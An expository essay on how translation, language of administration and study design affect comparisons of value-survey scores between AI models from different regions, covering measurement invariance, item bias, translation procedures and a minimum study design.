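# Comparing the Values of AI Models from Different Regions: Translation and Language Effects on Survey Items

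## What a difference in value scores can mean

Researchers study the values that AI language models express much as pollsters study people's values. They give a model survey questions and forced choices, then score its answers. Such a question, called a value item, has no correct answer, and its score records the value that the answer expresses. Companies in the United States, China, France and elsewhere now build widely used models, so many studies group models by developer origin, the country or region where the developer is based, and compare their scores. These comparisons usually also involve more than one language, which makes any difference in scores harder to interpret.

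Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, put 281 statements from the debating website Kialo to two American and two Chinese models. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3-70B, answering in English, agreed that "Developed countries should reduce the working year." DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen2.5-72B, answering in Chinese, disagreed. Negru and colleagues interpret the difference as cultural, with the American models leaning towards indulgence and the Chinese ones towards restraint. Other evidence does not fit this interpretation. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two other questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models and found that all twenty answered more like American people than Chinese people.

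The gap over the working year could have at least four sources. First, the models may differ in disposition, meaning how strongly they tend to favour leisure over work in any language. Second, the translation may have changed the question. The Chinese text came from Google Translate and no Chinese speaker checked it. If the translation was closer to "years of service", the item would be about retirement age instead of holidays. Third, the language of administration, meaning the language of the instructions, the item and the answer options, may matter even when the translation is perfect, because a model may follow instructions less well in one language or treat "agree" as a stronger word there. Fourth, the views on working hours in the Chinese texts each model learned from may differ from those in its English texts.

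That last source of difference has been observed, at least for politics. Osmonbekov (2026), in the *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports on researchers who asked American models the same political questions in both languages. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. The study, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, attributes the pattern to state-controlled media in the training data. Working hours are a less tightly controlled subject than Chinese leaders, so the effect there may be much smaller.

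Raw scores cannot separate the four sources, because all four changed together in the comparison above. Negru and colleagues also report each model's average scores in both languages. On long-term orientation, scored from −2 to +2, GPT-4.1 averages 0.18 in English and 0.64 in Chinese, while Qwen2.5-72B averages 0.18 in English and 0.73 in Chinese. Comparing GPT-4.1 in English with Qwen2.5-72B in Chinese therefore gives a gap of 0.55, nearly all of which is associated with the change of language and text, and very little with the developer. The indulgence reading has a similar weakness, because DeepSeek-R1-0528 in Chinese scores higher than either American model in English over all the statements that bear on indulgence.

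Asking every model in both languages does not by itself separate the effect of language from the effect of wording. A questionnaire version is one particular wording of an instrument in one language, so if each language has only one version, changing the language always changes the wording too. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, acknowledge this limitation in their main design, which can attribute a score difference only to language and version together.

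### How a model takes a questionnaire

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token from a very large body of books, articles and websites. In post-training, the developer tunes it on a smaller set of examples and human judgements so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests and behaves in ways the developer prefers. Models from one developer that share a training lineage form a model family, such as Qwen, GPT or Claude.

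Both pretraining and post-training can change a model's value scores. Most of the text a model is trained on in each language comes from pretraining, and the amount varies greatly between languages. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text on the internet is in English. Post-training can change survey answers as a side effect. Haslett and colleagues suspect, but could not test, that training models to be harmless also raises their scores on items about not hurting others.

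Haslett and colleagues used a typical procedure for giving survey items to a model. A standing instruction tells the model to respond only with a number from 1 to 5. A message then gives the five labelled options and one statement, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country." The model normally draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so its answer can change from one try to the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Haslett and colleagues therefore gave each questionnaire 20 times in every condition and averaged the answers to each item. The alternative, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token and gives the same answer each time. On some tries, the model refuses, replies that the item is inapplicable, or gives an output that nobody can match to an option.

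These technical choices can change a score by more than the differences being studied. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared the answers of Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 with those of Americans, using the average squared difference on a 0–1 scale. When the model wrote a justification before each answer, the difference was 0.022 with random sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. The difference between people in Germany and people in Iran was 0.069.

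### The instruments

The World Values Survey (WVS), one of four instruments that recur in this research, has surveyed people's social, political, moral and cultural values in many countries since 1981. Interviewers record each answer as a number. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) put 101 questions from the survey's 2017–2022 wave to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Haslett and colleagues used only 19, which ask how justifiable acts such as divorce or euthanasia are on a scale from 1 to 10.

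The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 (MFQ-2) has 36 statements, six each for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them.

The social psychologist Geert Hofstede's dimensions describe whole societies on six scales: power distance (acceptance of unequal power), individualism, uncertainty avoidance, motivation towards achievement and success, long-term orientation, and indulgence. Countries receive scores from 0 to 100. Researchers who place a model on the same scales have to decide for themselves which answers count towards each dimension.

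The Political Compass has 62 statements with four answer options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. Fixed weights turn the answers into a position on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The economic axis uses 18 statements, the social axis uses 43, and one statement counts towards neither.

### When two scores are comparable

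A score is evidence about a value only if some stable link connects the two. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, commonly writes that link as an equation:

x = intercept + loading × trait + error

Here x is the answer to one item, and the trait is the underlying value, which nobody observes directly. The loading is how many scale points the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and it is high for a mildly worded item that almost anyone would endorse. The error is everything else that affects the answer.

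An instrument has measurement invariance when, among respondents at the same level of the trait, the distribution of answers does not depend on the group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) gives this formal definition, which goes back to William Meredith. The groups may be two languages, two model families, or people and models.

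Researchers usually check for invariance at three levels. Configural invariance requires that the same items belong to the same trait in each group, but loadings and intercepts may differ. It shows that the instrument has the same structure in both groups, but doesn't justify comparing their numbers. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so one unit of the trait moves the answer by the same amount in every group. Researchers can then compare differences within groups. For example, they can test whether loyalty rises with authority as steeply in one language as in the other. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and researchers can compare average scores between groups only when it holds.

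A difference in intercepts can change a model's score even when its trait stays the same. Suppose an item has a loading of 1 in both languages, but its Chinese wording is milder, so the intercept is 1.0 in English and 1.5 in Chinese. A model with a trait level of 2 will average 3.0 in English and 3.5 in Chinese. This is a language shift, a change in one model's score when the same items are given in another language. A second model, with a trait level of 1, will average 2.0 in English and 2.5 in Chinese. The gap between the two models is 1.0 in each language because the intercept cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

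The level of invariance needed therefore depends on the comparison. Comparing an American model's English score with a Chinese model's Chinese score requires scalar invariance across the two languages, and so does interpreting a shift in one model's score between languages as a change in its values. Metric invariance across languages is enough to estimate how much this shift differs between two model families (the family-by-language interaction), provided the wording affects both families in the same way.

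Surveys of people often do not meet the scalar standard. *GYROval* (2026), which introduces a test of cultural values for models, notes that in a well-known index of emancipative values, only the items on personal choice over matters such as abortion are invariant across countries. It also notes that the index's creator, Christian Welzel, does not accept that strict invariance is required. The evidence is better for a short values questionnaire used in the European Social Survey, for which *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites findings of metric invariance. Welzel's position is easier to defend when countries' scores are far apart. But many of the gaps between models are a few tenths of a point, and an intercept difference of that size would be enough to create one.

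### Differential item functioning and the three kinds of bias

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when two groups at the same level of the trait answer it differently. In the invented example, the milder Chinese wording causes DIF because it adds half a point at every trait level. In a true group difference, the groups answer differently because their trait levels differ. In the equation, DIF is a group difference in the intercept or the loading, while a true difference is a difference in the trait.

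Telling them apart requires matching the groups on the trait before comparing their answers, usually using anchor items, which researchers assume are free of DIF. This matching is difficult for language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which deals with tests of ability, calls it ill-defined because the language itself changes how well models perform overall. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models in Chinese and English and found many items whose answers changed with the language. They decline to call these shifts DIF because they had not adjusted for an underlying trait.

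Cross-cultural researchers classify the ways a comparison can fail by their cause. In construct bias, the value itself does not correspond across the groups. For *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote dilemmas for twelve Chinese social values and mapped the values onto Shalom Schwartz's framework, which many Western instruments use. Prosperity, meaning national economic and military strength, had no direct counterpart in that framework. A Schwartz scale would therefore have no proper place for a forced choice between national strength and personal gain, however good the translation.

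Method bias comes from the procedure. For example, a model that tends to choose "agree" whatever the statement will agree that children should be taught loyalty to their country, and also agree with a reversed item that such loyalty does not matter. *GYROval* reports work by Meyer and colleagues suggesting that this is common. Across 56 models and 29 questionnaires, response bias made up 81–90% of the variance in answers, compared with 9–16% in people. If the tendency is stronger in Chinese than in English, it can shift the scores on every item at once. This is harder to detect than a single bad item, because the anchor items shift too and the change looks like a true difference.

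Item bias is confined to a single item and appears statistically as differential item functioning (DIF). For example, Negru and colleagues count it as uncertainty avoidance when a model agrees that the UK should stay in the EU if the only alternative is a hard Brexit. The American models agreed and the Chinese models did not. But a model trained on years of British argument about Brexit in English might agree for reasons unrelated to a dislike of uncertainty. An item about insurance or job security would not have this problem.

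### One set of weights, many languages

Survey researchers can give bilingual people a questionnaire in both languages, but people remember the first version while answering the second, and they soon get tired. A model doesn't tire, and it has no memory of earlier answers unless the researcher supplies it. It can also answer in every language using the same weights, the numbers fixed by training. Shao and colleagues sent 157 items to each of nine models five times in each of two languages, with every item as a separate request, for a total of 14,130 requests before retries.

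Whether those weights express one disposition or several is an open question. Shao and colleagues found that a classifier trained to tell the nine models apart by their English answers identified the right model in up to 78% of Chinese runs, compared with 11% for guessing. Trained on Chinese answers and tested on English ones, it reached 73%. So something about each model persists across the two languages, but it could as easily be a tendency to use the scale in a certain way or to decline certain items as a set of values.

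Other results look more like one model having several dispositions. In a study summarised by MIT Sloan, Lu, Song and Zhang found that both OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese and more independent and analytic ones in English. Sun and Wang (2025) dispute that finding in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*. The size of such shifts also varies widely between models. On Xu and colleagues' dilemmas, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 scored 88.06 in English and 63.55 in Chinese for supporting the Chinese social values, while Qwen3-8B scored 93.69 and 89.02. Mistral's training text is mainly English, so its low Chinese score may reflect poor understanding of the dilemmas more than a second set of values.

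Libovický raises a more basic doubt about whether a model's answers are related to one another as people's are. People who give one answer tend to give certain others, and those correlations are what justify speaking of a trait. In the Mistral setting that came closest to American averages, the correlations differed from the American ones more than those of any two countries in the comparison differed from each other. Libovický treats each conversation with a model as a separate respondent, following other researchers who describe a model as many agents or as a compressed library.

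If a model has one disposition, a shift in its scores between languages is measurement error, and better translations and procedures should reduce it. If the model has several dispositions, the shift is a property of the model, and a single score averages dispositions that users encounter separately in different languages.

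## Choose the claim and cross the conditions

A comparison of American and Chinese models can support claims about how the models differ in English, how each behaves in the language of its home market, how they differ on average across several languages, or how much each one changes from language to language. Two models can be far apart on one of these measures and almost identical on another, so researchers need to choose the claim before they collect answers.

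Testing only in English takes the least work. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions in English to twelve models and placed the answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The map arranges countries by how traditional or secular their people are, and by how far they value self-expression over economic and physical security. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including three sizes of Qwen2.5 and the Chinese model Yi-6B, were all in the self-expressive half. Every model received the questions in English, so translation cannot explain any gap between them. But the results don't show how Qwen2.5 would answer in Chinese, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge. English-only testing therefore suits a company choosing a model for English-speaking customers, but it is a poor guide to the answers Chinese-speaking users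 will get.

The natural way to test a claim about what people in each market encounter is to compare Chinese models in Chinese with American models in English. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) includes this comparison in a study of 19 models. Each model described 3,991 political figures, then rated how favourable its own descriptions were. The American models in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while the Chinese models in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Buyl and colleagues call this a compound effect of language and region, and the home-language comparison cannot separate the two.

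Averaging over languages gives each model a single number, which is useful for ranking models that will serve a multilingual public. That number depends on which languages are included. Buyl and colleagues tested each model only in the languages it supports, so their regional averages draw on somewhat different mixes of languages. Averaging also hides cases where a model's score rises in one language and falls in another.

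Studying the last claim, about how each model varies by language, can reveal gaps that English-only testing would miss. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked six models in nine languages how acceptable certain acts were, some involving institutions (tax evasion, whistleblowing) and others purely personal (deceiving a friend). In Mandarin, DeepSeek was stricter than Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok on the institutional dilemmas. The effect size was 0.158, meaning that in random pairs of ratings, DeepSeek's was stricter about 16 percentage points more often than it was looser. In English the figure was 0.046, too small to distinguish from chance, and there was no clear gap on the personal dilemmas in Mandarin. However, shifts alone don't show how close the models' answers are, since two models that never change between languages could still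 disagree about everything.

### The parts of a score

It helps to write a model's score on a questionnaire as a sum:

score = general level + origin + model + language + version + origin × language + model × language + origin × version + model × version + error

The origin term is what models from one country have in common. The model term is how one model differs from others of the same origin, and it can be large. On Nguyen and Ahmad's map, Qwen2.5-7B lies about 0.8 units from GPT-4o and about 4.8 units from Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model in its own family. The language term is what all wordings in a language have in common, and the version term is how one wording differs from the others in that language. The products are interactions. For example, model × language is how much further one model moves than others of its origin when the language changes. Error is the variation between runs.

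Each comparison cancels different terms in the sum. The home-language gap contains every term except the general level. If both models answer the same text, the language and version terms also cancel, leaving origin, model, their interactions with that text, and error. Subtracting one model's language shift from the other's also removes the origin and model terms, leaving only the interactions and error.

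Testing several versions of a question in each language cannot fully separate the effect of language from the effect of wording, because each wording exists in only one language. Adding versions does bring the estimated language effect closer to that of a typical wording.

The scoring method can also affect the language term. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) makes the point that when a program scores answers for sentiment, a language component describes the scored responses under one way of collecting and scoring them. Numbered survey answers mostly avoid this problem, but free-text answers do not, because the scoring program may treat two languages differently.

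### A worked example

Suppose an American model and a Chinese model answer a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, first in English and then in two Chinese translations.

| | English | Chinese, translation A | Chinese, translation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model | 60 | 52 | 57 |
| Chinese model | 58 | 50 | 55 |

With translation A, the American model scores 60 in English and the Chinese model scores 50 in Chinese, so the home-language gap is 10 points. When both models answer in the same language, the gap is 2 points, whether that language is English or Chinese. Each model scores 8 points lower in Chinese than in English, so the family-by-language interaction is zero. A newspaper could report the 10-point gap as a cultural divide between American and Chinese AI, even though 8 of those points come from switching from the English text to the Chinese text.

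With translation B, the language shift falls from 8 to 3 and the home-language gap from 10 to 5. The gap between the two models stays at 2. Because the models are unchanged, the 5-point drop in the language shift comes entirely from the choice of Chinese wording.

Translation B's scores are closer to the English ones, but this does not show that it is the better translation. Both models may really express this value less strongly in Chinese, and translation B may hide the difference by using a milder phrase. The English original may also be slanted. Deciding between the translations requires evidence beyond the scores, including further translations made independently by other people.

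Two translations are also too few to estimate the size of the shift precisely. If they are a random draw from all the reasonable translations, the average shift is 5.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −26 to 37. Running each questionnaire a thousand times would not narrow the interval, because repetition reduces only the error term. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives the general rule that averaging over more items, prompt variants or repetitions reduces the variation from each, while the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, remains until the researcher tries other choices.

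### Crossing prompt language with a stated country

Writing in Hindi and writing "I am from India" in English both give a model a cue about where the user lives. Jeripity Venkata (2026) separated the two cues in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to marry a partner chosen by one's family or whether to move abroad when ageing parents need support. The study covered ten countries and eight languages besides English. Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored all 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

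| Prompt language | Stated country | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| English | None | 4.23 |
| Local | None | 3.94 |
| Local | Yes | 3.74 |
| English | Yes | 3.71 |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of language, because they state the same country and differ only in the language of the prompt. The first row is less useful as a baseline because its 30 replies count only as United States replies. The scoring models always received the name of a country, so they rated these replies as advice to an American.

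Changing the language shifted the advice by just 0.03 points on average across the three models, but the models moved in different directions. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English (p = 0.017), while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist (p = 0.034). GPT-5.4's advice was also more individualist, by 0.09 points, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097).

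Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 responds to the stated country and ignores the language. That conclusion is too strong, because GPT-5.4's shift is two thirds the size of Gemini's and in the same direction. The evidence for the other two models is also modest. Correcting for three tests would lower the usual 0.05 threshold to about 0.017, leaving Claude's p-value borderline and Gemini's above the threshold.

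The contrast also includes the version term, because each language had only one translation, from Google Translate. Across the three models, the local-language prompt lowered the score by 0.25 in German, raised it by 0.25 in Portuguese and made no difference in Chinese. Either the languages or the translations could explain these results. Nigeria serves as a check because its local-language prompts were in English, so both conditions used the same text. Its scores differed by only 0.01.

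All three developers are American, so the audit cannot directly show how a model's origin affects its values. However, it shows the risk of letting one model represent a country. A researcher who tested only Claude would have reported that American models become more collectivist in the user's language, and one who tested only Gemini would have reported the opposite.

### Crossing origin with prompt language

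Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, took that risk in a study of what they call "Machine Culture". They crossed two model origins with two languages. GPT-4o represented the United States and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 represented China, with DALL-E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0 replacing them for drawing tasks. The eight tasks came from research on differences between East Asians and North Americans. In one, the model picked the two items that belong together from sets such as seagull, sky and dog. Others asked it to explain a colleague's lateness, draw a landscape or rate how often it would ideally feel various emotions. The researchers ran each task 100 times for each combination of origin and language, for a total of 3,200 observations.

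The results often reversed the human pattern. East Asians tend to pair things by relationship (seagull with sky) and Americans by category (seagull with dog), but GPT-4o scored higher than ERNIE on relational pairing (8.10 versus 6.04). Hu and colleagues conclude that neither a model's origin nor the prompt language reliably predicts which human culture it resembles. They propose that models have their own machine culture, which comes from the statistics of training and post-training.

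The difference of 2.06 between GPT-4o and ERNIE contains both the origin term and the model term. American models in general may favour relational pairing, or American and Chinese models may be alike on average, and GPT-4o happens to be high for an American model and ERNIE low for a Chinese one. With one model per origin, the data would look the same in either case. The 100 runs make the two models' scores very precise, but they add no information about any other model.

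Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that when one man and one woman represent their sexes in an experiment, the functional sample size is one, however many people take part. They cite a study of how credible mock jurors found 14 eight-year-old, 14 twelve-year-old and 14 adult witnesses. Individual witnesses differed so much that a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. Earlier studies with a single child and a single adult had contradicted one another, as one would expect given this variation. Wells and Windschitl suggest describing such results by naming the individuals compared. The Machine Culture data support the conclusion that ERNIE 4.5 paired fewer items by relationship than GPT-4o, which refutes the idea that every Chinese model is more relational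 than every American one. A claim about Chinese models in general would require testing more of them.

The language results have a similar weakness. On the pairing task, Hu and colleagues report no effect of language, with averages of 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English. But these averages hide opposite shifts of about 1.5 points in the two models, which nearly cancel out. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, while the published averages imply that GPT-4o scored 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English.

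On the lateness task, ERNIE blamed the individual more in English than in Chinese, while GPT-4o showed no significant change. The interaction was significant (F(1, 396) = 18.21, p < 0.001), but the two texts differ in more than language. The English text describes a coworker called "Z" at "a particular company" who keeps turning up late, while the Chinese text describes a team member with an ordinary name, Xiao Li, who is often late for meetings at a *danwei*, or work unit. ERNIE may respond to those details where GPT-4o does not, which would be a model × version interaction. A second Chinese text that kept "Z" and the company would help to show whether the language or the details caused the difference.

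### A minimum design

A study that makes claims about origin needs several models from each country, and it needs more of them the more models from the same country differ. With two per origin, the gap between the countries' averages must exceed about 4.3 times the standard deviation among same-country models to be significant at the 5% level. With five per origin the multiple is about 1.5, and with the ten per origin that Haslett and colleagues used, it is about 0.9. These figures assume that the models are independent, so two sizes of Qwen should not count as two full models. The analysis also has to treat models and wordings as samples from larger groups. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) explains how to do this with mixed models, a form of regression that estimates several sources of random variation at once.

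Models from one developer can react very differently to a change of language. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to six models and added up each model's distance from China's scores on the six dimensions. Switching from English to Chinese moved GPT-4.1 closer to China's scores by 151 points and GPT-5 by 10, but moved GPT-4 away by 100. DeepSeek-V3 moved closer by 65 points and V3.1 by 50. Whether DeepSeek shifts more than GPT therefore depends on which GPT model the researcher picks.

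Every model should answer in every language. Otherwise, a difference between models from different regions may reflect the languages tested. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) does this with nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus. Each model received Swiss referendum questions in four languages, using the government's official texts. These texts are probably more carefully worded than machine translations, but each question still has only one version per language.

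Each language, including English, therefore needs at least two versions. For some of the dilemmas, Powdthavee used two renderings per language, one literal and one more natural. Both came mainly from GPT-4o, so they may share its tendencies. A new English version carries risks too. When Nguyen and Ahmad replaced "How important is God" with a question about "the role of God", one model that had sometimes refused the original began to answer, but the item became the least stable of the ten. The rewording hid a non-answer problem without improving the measurement.

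Five models from each of two origins, tested in two languages with two versions per language, make 40 combinations. If each model completes all 36 MFQ-2 items 20 times per version, the study collects 28,800 short answers, which is feasible through the developers' APIs.

The main condition should not include a persona, such as an instruction to answer as a person from China. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) found that naming a country moved seven of eight models closer to that country's culture. The effect can also depend on the language. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, DeepSeek-V3 scored 95.5 for individualism in English and 102.5 in Chinese when the prompt named no country. With a Chinese persona, it scored 9.75 in English and 97.25 in Chinese. A researcher who used the persona throughout would have reported a language shift of 87.5 points instead of 7.

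## Prepare the translations and test whether they cause the shift

A second translation helps to separate the effects of language from those of wording only if both translations are sound and neither repeats the other's mistakes. In 1985 the German questionnaire for the International Social Survey Programme, which puts the same questions to people in many countries, mistranslated an item about taking part in demonstrations. Austria reused the mistranslated text, and researchers could not compare either country's answers to that item with those from other countries. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) recount the case in their guidelines for cross-cultural surveys. Comparing the German and Austrian texts would not have revealed the mistake, because both contained it.

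### How survey researchers translate a questionnaire

A translated questionnaire should read naturally to the people who answer it and stay close enough to the source that answers in different languages can be compared. These two aims conflict, and Dorer (2011) counts finding the best balance between them among the most important goals of questionnaire translation.

Back-translation is a widely used check in which one translator puts the English into Chinese and a second, who has not seen the original, puts the Chinese back into English. The researcher compares the two English texts and revises the Chinese wherever they differ. This catches plain errors such as a lost "not", a missing clause or a word taken in the wrong sense. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng et al., 2026) used it on a ten-item English scale that measures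 how empathic people find a piece of technology. A panel of bilingual experts had trouble translating "The system seemed emotionally intelligent", and back-translation showed that their Chinese meant intelligence conveyed through emotion. A second panel replaced their wording with 情感智能, a compound noun for emotional intelligence, and the back-translation then matched the original.

But back-translation compares two English texts, neither of which respondents read. A stiff word-for-word translation often comes back as perfect English, and a skilled back-translator may fix a poor one without noticing. Words that look alike in two languages are especially risky. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines' *Appendix C (Examples of Common Causes of Mistranslation)* warns that the German "intim" does not always correspond to "intimate" but is usually back-translated that way. Mohler and colleagues no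 longer recommend the method and advise researchers to assess the translated text directly.

A recommended team procedure is TRAPD, which stands for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Two or more translators work independently from the source text. They then meet with a reviewer and people who know survey design to compare the drafts item by item and look for wording better than any of them. An adjudicator approves the result for a pretest on people from the target population, and the team revises whatever those people misunderstand. Everyone keeps notes so later users can see why the team chose a phrase.

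Comparing two drafts shows the team where the English allows two readings. When money is short, the translators can split the questionnaire by taking items in turn, but most items then have only one draft to discuss. Expert review can still miss problems that ordinary respondents would notice. One European Social Survey translation used the technical term "phytotherapie" for "herbal remedies". An independent assessor passed it as correct, although most people probably would not have understood it. Clerical slips, such as answer options in reverse order, also need a separate check. In a study of models, a reversed scale could make a large language shift appear where there is none.

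If an English item has no good equivalent in another language, no translation procedure can fix it. Advance translation addresses this by having translators try translating the draft English before it is finalized. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the European Social Survey did this in German, Italian, Lithuanian, Polish and Serbian before finalizing its new value items. The method finds only the problems that arise in the languages tried, and those five are all European. It also comes too late for the Political Compass or the MFQ-2, whose English texts already exist. A researcher who alters them to ease translation has made a new version of the questionnaire and should test it in English too.

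### Official and machine translations

Many studies of models skip all of this and use machine translation, as Negru and colleagues and Jeripity Venkata did with Google Translate. Mohler and colleagues consider that unwise unless people carefully review the output. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) describes a modest review. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated survey questions into Persian, Turkish and Arabic. For each language, three bilingual reviewers then rated 100 randomly chosen questions from 1 to 5 for accuracy, naturalness, precision of terms, and whether people would respond to the translation as they would to the English.

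The average ratings were 4.72 for Persian, 4.54 for Turkish and 4.29 for Arabic. These averages are good, but a good average can include unacceptable items. The Arabic average could be 4.29 even if ten questions in a hundred were unacceptable, provided the rest averaged about 4.7. On a short questionnaire, one or two unacceptable items could produce a language shift by themselves. The ratings for individual items are therefore more useful than the mean, because researchers can use them to identify which questions to fix or drop.

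Official translations have usually had more scrutiny, and a study that compares models with survey respondents needs the wording the respondents answered. But official translations can still contain serious faults. Rudnev (2016), in *"Church attendance" question in WVS-5*, checked one World Values Survey item in the questionnaires for Islamic societies. Only the Moroccan and Malaysian versions clearly asked about praying, while the other seven asked about attending a mosque or were ambiguous. Official wording can also change between survey waves, so a study should name the wave as well as the language.

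The official translation may have been in a model's training data, perhaps alongside typical answers, while a new translation is less likely to have been. Comparing an official translation with a new one, with the same human review for both, therefore tests more than comparing two machine translations.

### What translation does to a value scale in human surveys

Even careful translation does not guarantee comparable scores. The European Social Survey translates its questions rigorously. Until recently, it measured Schwartz's ten basic values by giving respondents 21 short portraits of people and asking how much each person was like them. Davidov and De Beuckelaer (2010) tested this scale in *How Harmful are Survey Translations?*, using about 17,000 respondents in each of two survey rounds. The respondents came from ten countries or language regions and answered in English, French, German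 or Dutch.

Scalar invariance failed across the ten groups in both rounds, so their average scores were not safely comparable. Davidov and De Beuckelaer then compared the groups in pairs, using a weaker standard called partial scalar equivalence. A value meets this standard if at least two of its items have equal loadings and intercepts in both groups. At least one value failed in 22 of 30 different-language pairs (73%) and in 8 of 16 same-language pairs (50%). Three or more values failed in six of the different-language pairs and in none of the same-language pairs.

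These results suggest that translation does some harm, though less than the 73% figure implies, since half of the same-language pairs also had a failing value. With so few pairs, an ordinary significance test could not distinguish the gap of 23 percentage points from chance. Countries that share a language, such as Britain and Ireland, also tend to be culturally similar, and Davidov and De Beuckelaer acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of language and culture.

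Comparing language groups within one country removes some of that cultural distance. In Belgium, Switzerland, Estonia and Ukraine, European Social Survey items on political trust and satisfaction with politics were at least partly invariant between language groups, once the analysis accounted for differences in how the groups used the answer scale. This suggests that some apparent differences between languages come from how people use the scale, although these items are not about values.

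For its 2025–26 round, the European Social Survey replaced the 21 portraits with 20 new items. Each old portrait had two sentences, so a respondent could agree with one and not the other. Each new item has one statement, usually in a single sentence, such as "It is important to this person to make their own decisions about their life." Notes for translators explain the intended sense of particular words, and an outside company verified the translations. Sommer and colleagues warn that scores from the two scales are not directly comparable. They could not yet test the new scale for invariance because the data had not come in.

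The revision exposed two problems that matter for models: the old scale had separate versions for men and women, and the new English uses "they" for a single person, which has no equivalent in most of the survey's other languages. The survey therefore allows translators to follow the grammatical gender of the word for "person", so a French translation can refer to *la personne* as *elle* ("she").

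The second problem is that respondents may not know which state or period an item refers to. Researchers in Germany interviewed 21 people in Arabic, German and Russian about how they understood the items. One item describes a person who wants a strong state that can protect its people, and some participants asked which state it meant. Ukrainian refugees also wondered whether to describe themselves before the war or at the time of the interview. The survey team added "now" to the introduction and told translators that "the state" is that of the country where the respondent lives. This definition clarifies the item for a refugee in Germany but not for a model, which doesn't live in any country.

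### Where English–Chinese items go wrong

In 2014 the Pew Research Center reported that only 14% of people in China thought belief in God was necessary for morality, the lowest share in forty countries. The New York Review of Books' *Chinese Atheists?* traced this figure to the Chinese survey company's translation of "God" as 上帝 (*shangdi*). The term once meant any supreme deity, but in modern China it refers almost only to the God of Protestant Christianity. An earlier survey, which asked about heaven (天) and Buddha, had found that 44% of Chinese respondents agreed that life and death depend on the will of heaven. Pew at first defended the wording, then withdrew the Chinese results in May 2014 and called the term a mistranslation.

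Back-translation would probably have missed this, because 上帝 translates back to "God". A second translator could easily have chosen the same word, since it is a standard equivalent. The same problem arises whenever a researcher asks a model in Chinese how important God is, as one World Values Survey question does. A low score could reflect a secular disposition or the narrower meaning of 上帝. Repeating the question with a broader term would help show which.

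The word "refugee" raises a similar problem. Graph Paper Diaries' *Lost in Translation*, a blog post summarising a Quartz article, describes a survey in which 46% of people in China and 15% in the United States said they would take a refugee into their home. The Chinese word can mean anyone who has suffered a calamity, including someone from the same country. Respondents in the two countries may therefore have been picturing different kinds of people, though the post does not show how much of the gap this explains.

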